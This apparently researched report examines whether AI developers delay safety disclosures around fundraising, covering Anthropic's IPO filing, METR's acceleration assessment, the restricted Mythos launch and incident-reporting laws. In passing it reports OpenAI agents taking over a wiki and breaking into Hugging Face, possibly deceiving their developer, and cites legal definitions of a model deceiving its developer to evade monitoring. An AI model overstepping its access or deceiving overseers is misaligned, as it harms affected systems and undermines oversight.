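Anthropic also told investors that it might delay a launch for safety reasons. This warning makes caution legally easier, because a buyer who has read it will find it hard to sue over a postponed model. The company's structure also makes delay easier. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose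 members have no financial stake will elect most of the directors (Anthropic explains both arrangements on the S-1's opening pages). New shareholders therefore can't force the company to hurry a launch, although a falling share price could still put pressure on executives and staff who own stock.

Anthropic's IPO filing lists the company's views on safety as a risk because they could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

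The amendments contained newer information than the original filing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a paragraph about the pace of Anthropic's research. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, on 2 November, it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards.

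A correction like this keeps a risk factor from misleading by omission. Nobody outside Anthropic has explained why the company made the change. Its lawyers may have noticed the problem, the SEC may have asked about it, or METR's researchers, who had just spent eleven weeks studying the company's data, may have raised it.

The first amendment also showed that Anthropic had gone from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Some critics had accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results by leaving them out of the S-1. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the company had published the S-1 only 26 days after the quarter ended, too soon to prepare full results, and predicted that they would appear in the next amendment. The results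 did appear there, 16 days before pricing.

### Too calm, or written for the wrong readers?

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argued that Anthropic had played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety. In this reading, the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much like an ordinary business as possible. It mentioned existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment as a routine engineering problem.

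Anthropic briefly warned its shareholders of existential risk, which most companies do not do. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The rough test for uncertain events is to multiply probability by magnitude. By that test, a 10 percent chance of losing a $1.5 trillion company is an expected loss of $150 billion, nearly twice what the IPO raised. Anyone who takes Amodei's estimate seriously could reasonably want the company to say more.

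A securities lawyer might answer that the estimate covers AI from every developer, so an investor who bought bank shares instead would be no safer, and the risk gives little reason to prefer one stock to another. The SEC's rules discourage generic risk factors for much the same reason. The argument holds for human extinction but is weaker for a smaller disaster that one company's model might cause, so Anthropic's warnings about its own internal use of Claude are more useful to investors.

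Mowshowitz's point about the cost of safety is harder to answer. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presented recursive self-improvement as central to its business plan and said that without it, the company would lose to its rivals. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow its progress only as part of an industry-wide effort. Its safety policy is consistent with this. Zinner quotes the company as saying of its more demanding recommendations for the industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Investors could fairly conclude that Anthropic might delay a particular launch but wouldn't fall behind its competitors for long.

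Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business scholar at Tufts University, made a different criticism, that the filing neglects risks to the public. Anthropic did mention some, such as surveillance by authoritarian governments and the concentration of wealth and power. But an S-1 is written for investors, so the August risk report is a better place to look for harm to everyone else. Anthropic wrote much of that report voluntarily, though, and could say less next time, when it might have unhappy shareholders to consider.

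### The fortnight before trading

The most important safety statement in the filing concerned a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for itself on dangerous capabilities. Zinner explains that the company can meet this threshold in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost. The other is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, so the threshold can be met before the doubling has been measured.

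METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to estimate how fast its models were improving. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records of test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

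The main public estimate comes from an index that combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, there would be 0.9 years of extra progress each year, about 0.7 of it due to AI.

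These figures put Anthropic close to the threshold but don't settle whether it had crossed it. When METR included models from all developers in the index, its estimate for Anthropic fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing, so the public couldn't see it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable motive both for an AI company worried about a race and for any company that wants to protect its lead. METR's contract let it disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

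METR criticized Anthropic's August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by then, although most of the researchers involved, both at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

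The criticism arose because Anthropic had written two versions of the August report. In the public version, it reported a large speed-up from AI, though by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic added in the private version that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the private version's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. This is below 2, so the public statement was literally correct, but it gave readers a more reassuring impression than Anthropic's own staff had.

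In this case, both dates are known: Anthropic recorded its doubt in August, and the public learned of it on 5 November, two to three months later. That was slow, but it was still 13 days before the shares were priced. An outside evaluator disclosed the doubt. Anthropic had agreed to give the evaluator access, and the evaluator had a contractual right to publish its conclusions.

The Associated Press covered METR's assessment the same day, so investors could learn of it without reading METR's website. Scripps News carried the story as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's public findings, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts.

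On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it didn't believe this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In an amendment the next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic also deleted its earlier statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

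### Did the filing prompt the statement?

The threshold statement may have appeared on 10 November because the law required it, because the filing brought forward an announcement Anthropic was going to make anyway, or by coincidence.

Where the announcement appeared suggests that the filing mattered. Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was still the August report. If Anthropic had followed its usual practice, it would probably have announced such a milestone in a risk report or a separate post. The timing also fits, because Anthropic needed a prospectus with a price range for the road show, which opened that day. A material change to the risk factors after that would have been awkward, because the company would have had to send buyers a correction while it was selling to them.

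The risk of liability gave Anthropic another reason to act. Once METR had called it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold in July, an old sentence saying that no model exceeded that threshold could have looked misleading to a court. Under Section 11, share buyers wouldn't have had to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

METR's assessment is a competing explanation. Anthropic first said on 2 November, three days before METR published its report, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But Anthropic probably knew METR's main findings by then. It had the right to redact the report, so it must have seen a draft before 5 November, and METR had finished its work at the company four days before the first amendment.

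The underlying data were also changing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, about six weeks earlier. Another card gave a figure of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when the newest internal models were included. Anthropic had been publishing much of this trend before its S-1 became public, which is evidence against a plan to hide it until after the sale. It also wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it planned "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration".

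The IPO filing most likely led Anthropic to make the statement sooner. METR's work and the rising estimates would probably have led it to decide soon anyway, but the filing gave it a deadline and a legal reason not to wait for its next risk report. No internal message or testimony confirms this. If this explanation is right, the IPO shortened the delay by weeks at most, but those were the weeks before investors bought the shares.

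The statement also left out which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and when. Anthropic's policy contains plans for a company at this threshold, such as recording all critical AI development work and using AI to watch for dangerous behavior by staff and models. But on 10 November Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", and it didn't tell buyers what having crossed the threshold would cost them.

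This may not have been bad news for shareholders, since a developer whose models improve twice as fast may be both more dangerous and more valuable. Anthropic may have had less reason to hide it than to hide a failed safeguard, so the statement is a weaker test of whether the company delays safety disclosures.

### The proof that came after pricing

Two days after the pricing, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found the proof with Claude. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

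A company seeking the highest price would have wanted this news out before 18 November. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares, so each extra dollar per share would have raised another $956 million. But existing shareholders had less to lose from the wait than this suggests, because the new investors bought only about 5 percent of the company. If the proof added 1 percent, or $15 billion, to Anthropic's value, the new investors gained about $0.8 billion and existing shareholders kept the rest.

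Publicity limits might explain the wait, but two facts count against this. An astonishing result announced during the road show could have looked like an attempt to promote the shares, and lawyers might have wanted to add it to the prospectus. But Anthropic had published the Mythos 5.2 system card the day before the road show opened, so it did not stop talking about its models. The pricing also didn't end the period of caution. Dealers must normally keep supplying buyers of newly listed shares with the prospectus for 25 days after the offering begins, and companies tend to watch their publicity until that period ends, which in this case was in the second week of December. A lawyer who objected to the proof on 17 November would probably have objected on 20 November too.

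The simplest explanation is that the proof wasn't ready. The date Alpöge and Claude finished it is not public, and a company would have checked such a result very carefully before announcing it, since a mistake announced during the sale could have led to lawsuits. Until that date is known, the timing shows only that some of Anthropic's best publicity of the year came too late for the sale.

The release of Mythos 5.2 is more consistent with the suspicion that companies time launches around fundraising. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic was considering releasing a model before its IPO in response to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mythos 5.2 may be that model, and its card is dated nine days before the IPO was priced, when investors could still take it into account. But Anthropic was releasing models every few weeks by then, so a launch near the road show was likely anyway.

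### SpaceX, xAI and what registration added

SpaceX's June filing had to cover xAI as well as rockets and satellites, so xAI's safety record went through the same legal process as Anthropic's, five months earlier. The filing was less likely than Anthropic's to break safety news because xAI's best-known failure, Grok's sexualized pictures of real people, had been public since January. SpaceX could still give investors new information about what the scandal might cost in fines and lawsuits.

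The size of the listed company could also affect which safety risks it had to disclose. Reports during xAI's last private round valued it at about $230 billion, and SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion at its IPO. If xAI's value hadn't changed, it made up about 13 percent of the combined company. A safety failure that wiped out a tenth of xAI's value would then have reduced SpaceX's by little more than 1 percent, which a lawyer could argue was immaterial. The same failure at an independent developer would cost its shareholders 10 percent. A developer that joins a larger company before listing may therefore have less to disclose, even though its models are just as dangerous.

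Anthropic's registration brought out some safety information that its private funding rounds had not. The company raised $95 billion in February and May without having to publish any account of its risks. In the autumn, it had to publish one, take legal responsibility for it and correct it twice in 15 days. In those corrections, Anthropic admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration and stated that it had met its threshold.

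Anthropic's system cards, its August report and METR's reviews described the models in far more detail than the S-1 did, and most of them would presumably have existed without an IPO. METR published another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October, six days before the S-1 became public. It disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole document but had made no redactions. Private investors may also have received similar information in confidence. If so, registration informed the public more than it informed the people with the most money at stake.

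The SEC's correspondence with Anthropic could show whether the regulator asked for the changes of 2 and 10 November. The SEC publishes such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December at the earliest. Anthropic's earlier drafts of the statement, which it had to make public before the road show, could show when it first wrote about the acceleration.

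## Can warning of danger raise a company's value?

A warning that a powerful model is dangerous could raise its developer's share price. A model that can break into computers is also a very good programmer, and a bank may want to buy from the developer that found the danger first. A developer that warns of a danger may also help to write the rules, which could then suit it better than they suit its rivals. The claim that companies hold back safety news until after a share sale assumes that the news would lower the price, which is reasonable for a failed safeguard but may not hold for a warning of this kind.

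Suppose a developer worth $500 billion announces that its new model is unusually good at hacking. Investors raise their forecast of its profits by 10 percent, but they also see a 5 percent chance that an accident or a ban will halve its value. The company is now worth:

$500 billion × 1.10 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.5) = $536 billion

This developer would want to publish its warning before the pricing date, not after it.

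### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company offered it for defensive security work to 11 outside partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

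Seven weeks later, Anthropic's valuation had risen to $965 billion, from $380 billion in February. But its annualized revenue had also grown, from $10 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May. According to *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026), revenue had already reached $30 billion by the week of the Mythos announcement, so more than half of that growth came before the public warning.

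Nolan's figures imply annualized revenue of about $19 billion at the start of March. February's valuation was 20 times that, and May's was 20.5 times the revenue in May. This rough comparison suggests that the valuation grew in line with revenue and that the warning added little. However, investors had agreed on February's valuation in January, when revenue was lower, and the warning may have attracted customers. The announcement also revealed how capable the model was, so even a sudden jump in the valuation wouldn't have shown that investors were responding to the danger.

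### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic said it was being cautious, and in the model's system card it attributed the decision to a "large increase in capabilities". Outside tests confirmed the increase. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. It also took over a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, with nobody defending it. On a US government test of attacks on software, Mythos scored 57.2, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both released later, scored 40.7 and 38.1. A general release in April would have given attackers a much better tool than any they could otherwise get. The programmer Willison (2026) accepted this reasoning on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting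 Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Mosk compared the large companies that had access to Mythos with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms excluded. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and still fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of these flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent, while the number exploited did not change. The companies weren't a random sample, and Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules. The results suggest that the restricted launch helped defenders, but they can't show why Anthropic chose it or what a general release would have done.

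Anthropic warned publicly about Mythos but was late to publish the details of its risks, according to a critic on an online forum. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that partners had the model well before 7 April, and that the company's safety policy required it to publish an account of the risks sooner. Mosk's data support the point about early access, since the partners' disclosures had nearly doubled by March.

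A second explanation is that the restriction was good for Anthropic's brand. Paulo Shakarian, an artificial intelligence professor at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use, about a third of one percent of its annualized revenue, and planned to charge them afterwards. Early estimates put the price at about five times that of Claude Opus. The company also offered to help governments and invited other developers to help set industry standards. Amazon, one of the partners, invested $5 billion in the May funding round, according to Fortune (2026). This shows that Anthropic stood to benefit from the restriction, but not that it restricted the model for that reason.

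Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to everyone. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, thought this likely because the company had implied that Mythos was many times larger than Opus. Anthropic was short of capacity that spring, and its May funding announcement listed more computing power among the uses for the money. Anthropic also disclosed in a risk update that its own staff were using the model heavily for coding and generating data. But a company that is short of chips can raise prices or limit each customer's use without confining customers to defensive security work.

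Anthropic's actions in June help to separate these explanations. On 9 June, 63 days after the warning, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, which Nolan (2026) called a considerable step for a company that had deemed such models too dangerous. Anthropic kept Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A chip shortage may have influenced when the public got a model of this class, but it can't explain why Anthropic kept restricting the version with fewer safeguards. Caution explains that better, but the desire for a good reputation is harder to rule out, because a company that wanted to look careful would have done much the same.

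### GPT-2 and the length of a head start

Amodei was working at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce convincing fake text. OpenAI then released the model in stages. In July, while the full version was still unavailable, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the company. OpenAI published the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. There is no good evidence that the warning attracted Microsoft, but it evidently didn't prevent the investment.

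Withholding a model does not prove that it is powerful, since a developer with a weak model loses little by keeping it private. The danger of GPT-2 depended on how people might use its text, which was hard to test in advance. Anthropic's claims about Mythos were easier to check because software makers could examine the flaws it found. Mozilla fixed 271 of these flaws in its Firefox browser before the public had access to the model.

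Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, modeled in July when a restricted launch helps defenders. In each one-week round, a defender tries to find a flaw or to build, test or ship a repair, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. An attacker has fewer steps to complete, and can also work out an attack by studying the repair. A developer can release its new model to both sides at once, to neither, or to the defender first. It chooses the option with the highest payoff:

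payoff = defender's welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks withheld from the attacker)

Giving both sides better models didn't help the defender much. As both moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos, attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per round and the defender's losses hardly changed. If the defender had Mythos while the attacker had the previous Claude model, attacks fell to 0.26 per round and losses fell by more than a quarter. The best head start was 24 weeks with two flaws to fix and about 12 weeks with one.

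These numbers are rough. Landolt and colleagues set the cost of delay themselves, and took the AI models' abilities from estimates by a panel of AI personas running on GPT-5.1. Their own model also includes only one developer, so the attacker can't turn to a rival's product. Anthropic waited far less than 168 days before releasing Fable 5, but Fable 5's safeguards kept attackers from getting its full hacking ability.

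Under the formula, if a restricted launch improves a developer's reputation or valuation, the developer loses less from each week of delay, and the best head start becomes longer. This makes caution and self-interest hard to tell apart, because a developer that cares only about defenders and one that also wants to impress investors could both hold a model back.

### OpenAI's postponed IPO

In June 2026, the month OpenAI submitted its draft IPO filing, press reports attributed a possible delay to the company's finances and market conditions. On 11 September, Sam Altman gave a different reason in an interview with Fortune, saying that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" because of "everything happening with safety" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He ruled out an IPO in 2026 and said the company felt no pressure to hurry.

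The financial explanation fits the early doubts better, because the June reports came before OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack and before the public knew about the German wiki. Investors' lukewarm response to OpenAI's autumn funding round also supports it. But the company's finance chief told a conference on 8 September that annualized revenue had grown 20 percent between June and July, which suggests that the company wasn't too weak to list.

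Altman's explanation fits the events of September. The wiki story was a week old, and a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, prompting calls to slow down. But Anthropic went ahead with its own IPO two months later, so general alarm about AI did not make a listing impossible. OpenAI was also talking to private investors within days of the interview, so although safety may have been a reason not to sell shares to the public, it evidently didn't stop the company from trying to sell them privately.

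Both accounts can be true. Finances may have raised doubts in June, and the summer's incidents may have settled the matter by September. Safety problems are also financial problems for a company about to list, because they can put buyers off. Altman's remark could mean that OpenAI needed time to make its models safer, or that investors would pay more later. He had reason to prefer the first interpretation, since waiting for safety sounds more responsible than waiting for a better price.

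If Altman's account is right, safety news delayed a share sale, not the other way around.

### Share prices after AI incidents

Private developers have no daily share price, so the evidence on how investors react to bad news comes from listed companies, most of which do not sell AI as their main product. Researchers usually measure the abnormal return, which is the change in a company's share price minus the change expected from the overall market's movement.

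Share prices fell on average after 120 failures of AI services at listed companies, and small companies lost more than large ones. Accuracy failures caused the largest drops, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. A flaw that lets strangers misuse a model might therefore cost a developer less than one that causes errors in customers' work.

The size of the typical loss is very uncertain. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal return of −21 percent, but from only five American companies, so one very large loss could account for much of it. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* studies a related kind of bad news, using incidents from 2012 to 2022. After correcting for share prices' tendency to move together and to swing more widely around an incident, it finds no statistically significant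 loss across all incidents, though data breaches still cost companies 1.3 percent of their market value on average, or $1.9 billion.

AI news is especially hard to study in this way because it can move the whole market, as Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) points out. Suppose a developer's shares fall 5 percent after an accident, and the same news pulls the market index down 2 percent. A researcher who subtracts the index's fall will find a loss of 3 percent and understate the damage.

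Investors don't seem to treat all talk of AI danger as bad news. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles by the type of risk they discussed and tested whether shares more exposed to each type earned different returns. It found consistent evidence of this only for misinformation. Misinformation news tended to come with clearer policy, and investors seem to have demanded higher returns from shares that did badly when policy was uncertain. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024) reported that companies that disclosed more AI risks had more volatile shares. Volatility includes both rises and falls, so this doesn't show that disclosing the risks lowered share prices.

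Disclosing a risk early may reduce the damage to a company's share price when something goes wrong. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others (2026), who found that share prices reacted less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have lowered the price when they first read the warning, in which case the company suffered part of the loss earlier instead of avoiding it. Or companies that disclose risks may be better prepared for incidents.

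Either way, a company has a reason to publish a broad warning before it sells shares. The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. Such warnings may become less informative as they spread. Companies that warned about cybersecurity used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, but that link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include the warning regardless of their exposure.

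### Warnings and admissions

A warning about capability describes what a company's models can do or may soon be able to do. It often applies to the whole industry and can also advertise the company. An admission describes something that went wrong at a particular company, such as a safeguard that failed or a test that staff skipped. It gives customers a reason to leave and investors a reason to sue, and raises the question of when the company found out.

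Evidence for the claim about delay has to come from admissions, meaning disclosures of problems that a company knew about before the pricing date and that would have made buyers pay less. The Mythos announcement doesn't qualify, even though it described a present danger, because the danger came from the model's strength. Anthropic's November statement that its research had accelerated past its threshold is also mostly a warning, but disclosing its earlier failure to notice an acceleration is an admission. So is OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research and didn't disclose it.

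Counting warnings and admissions together could hide a delay in admissions. Suppose a developer normally publishes ten warnings and six admissions in three months. Before a share sale, it publishes 14 warnings, because they impress investors, and holds back three of the admissions. The total rises from 16 to 17, so the developer appears slightly more open.

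## Which rules could keep safety disclosure from waiting on fundraising?

A company can time a safety disclosure around a share sale only if it chooses the date. A rule can remove that choice by requiring disclosure within a fixed number of days after an event, such as a launch or an accident, whether or not the company is raising money.

How well this works depends on who controls the event, because the disclosure lag has two parts:

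lag = time from discovery to the event that starts the clock + time allowed after that event

If the clock starts only when executives conclude that a problem is serious, a short reporting deadline doesn't limit how long they take to reach that conclusion. Suppose an engineer raises an alarm on 1 March and executives decide on 1 April that the problem is serious. With a 72-hour deadline, the report is due on 4 April, 34 days after the alarm.

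### Deadlines in California, New York, Illinois and Europe

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer must publish a report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model. If the developer has annual revenue above $500 million, the report must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as the report. A large developer that published its card 42 days after launch, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now violate the law.

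The developer still chooses the launch date, so it could hold back a model with alarming results until after a share sale. The launch rule also doesn't apply when a developer gives outsiders a model mainly for development or evaluation, so a company might describe an early release as a test to avoid the rule.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have given them 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, but the governor vetoed it.

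New York has since adopted the shorter deadline. Its governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting by putting off that determination.

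Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they reasonably believe one has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before the governor signed it, requires the report to go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

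The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign, sets specific deadlines. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or rights. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

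Separate EU rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports on these systems as an early warning for the national authorities that supervise products. The EU published amendments to the AI Act on 24 July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The rules are not yet in force, and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives their new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

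| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, launch | Deployment | None | The public |
| California, incident | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, incident | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, incident | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general |
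| Illinois, audit | Receipt of the auditor's report | 30 days | The public and the state, with redactions |
| EU Code of Practice, incident | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

New York and Illinois have launch rules much like California's, but only Illinois requires an annual independent audit of large developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), this requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result.

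The audit might not reveal bad news before a share sale. The developer hires the auditor, so it can influence when the audit finishes, and it has 30 days after that to publish. The bill also limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks and launch reports. The incident deadlines are in another section, so an auditor might not have to check whether the developer met them.

### An incident ten days before closing

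Suppose a private developer discovers a critical safety incident on 1 March 2027, and its funding round closes on 11 March. New York would require a report by 4 March, a week before closing. California would allow the developer to wait until 16 March, five days after it received the money. Under the EU code, the report would be due on 6 March for a cybersecurity breach, on the closing date for a death, and on 16 March for a serious injury.

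The difference matters more for companies that raise money often. Under a 15-day rule, a developer that closes three share sales a year has 45 days, or 12 percent of the year, on which it could discover an incident and legally wait until after closing to report it. Under a 72-hour rule, it has nine such days, or 2.5 percent. New York's law covers any frontier model operating in the state, so most large developers will have to meet the shorter deadline.

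But a report on 4 March may reach neither investors nor the public. All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests. They will publish annual summaries, but only with anonymous, combined figures. California's begin in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. The March incident might therefore first appear publicly ten months later, as part of a total that doesn't name the company.

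The confidential report would still create a dated record of what the company knew. The exemption stops a journalist from requesting the report, but it wouldn't by itself stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy in a fraud case. An executive who knows this record exists has more reason to tell investors about the incident.

New York's office may also be able to test whether fundraising delays disclosure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large private developers to list every owner with a stake of 5 percent or more and to update the list after a material change, so the office will have both incident reports and some evidence of recent share sales. However, none of the three states' laws requires incident reports to include the date the developer discovered the incident. Adding that date to the form would let officials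 calculate disclosure lags with almost no extra work, though this option is untested.

### What counts as an incident?

These deadlines apply to very few events. In all three states, the theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The only other event that counts is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

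A fall in a company's value doesn't count as property damage, so if a failed safeguard cut a developer's valuation from $500 billion to $400 billion, none of investors' $100 billion loss would count towards the $1 billion threshold.

OpenAI's agents caused no known injuries when they took over the German wiki or broke into Hugging Face, so either incident would probably count only under the deception category. Lawyers could argue for months about whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the risk was materially higher. California's law was in force at the time, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported either incident to the state.

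The EU code covers cyberattacks without requiring an injury, so the Hugging Face attack fits it better. But OpenAI told the public the day after discovering the attack, so a five-day rule would have changed little. The longer delay came between the first security alarm and the discovery, and a reporting deadline doesn't make a company investigate its alarms faster.

Broader definitions would catch more incidents but also produce premature reports. The laws partly allow for such reports. All three states let a developer amend its report, and the EU code lets it submit an incomplete first report, followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The European Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which casts doubt on whether this will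 hold in practice.

Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report a suspicion, since a false alarm can't affect their share price, but it also keeps investors from finding out. One compromise, which no state has tried, would require a confidential report within 72 hours, then a short public notice after 30 days or before the next share sale closes, whichever came first. The notice could name the model and the type of failure without giving details that would help attackers.

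Small developers, those with revenue of $500 million or less, don't have to publish safety frameworks or pay for audits, although they must report incidents if they train frontier models. Only large developers can be fined for late reports. A startup with one frontier model and an urgent need for cash could have a stronger motive than Google to stay silent, but it would face no fine under these laws.

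### Deadlines that companies miss

A legal deadline doesn't guarantee prompt disclosure. US law requires the sponsors of many drug trials to post results on a public registry within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 64 percent of the trials, and on time for 41 percent. The median time to report results was 424 days, 59 days over the limit.

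The government could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but it hadn't fined any. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, so the overall compliance rate may understate how often AI companies would comply with a similar rule.

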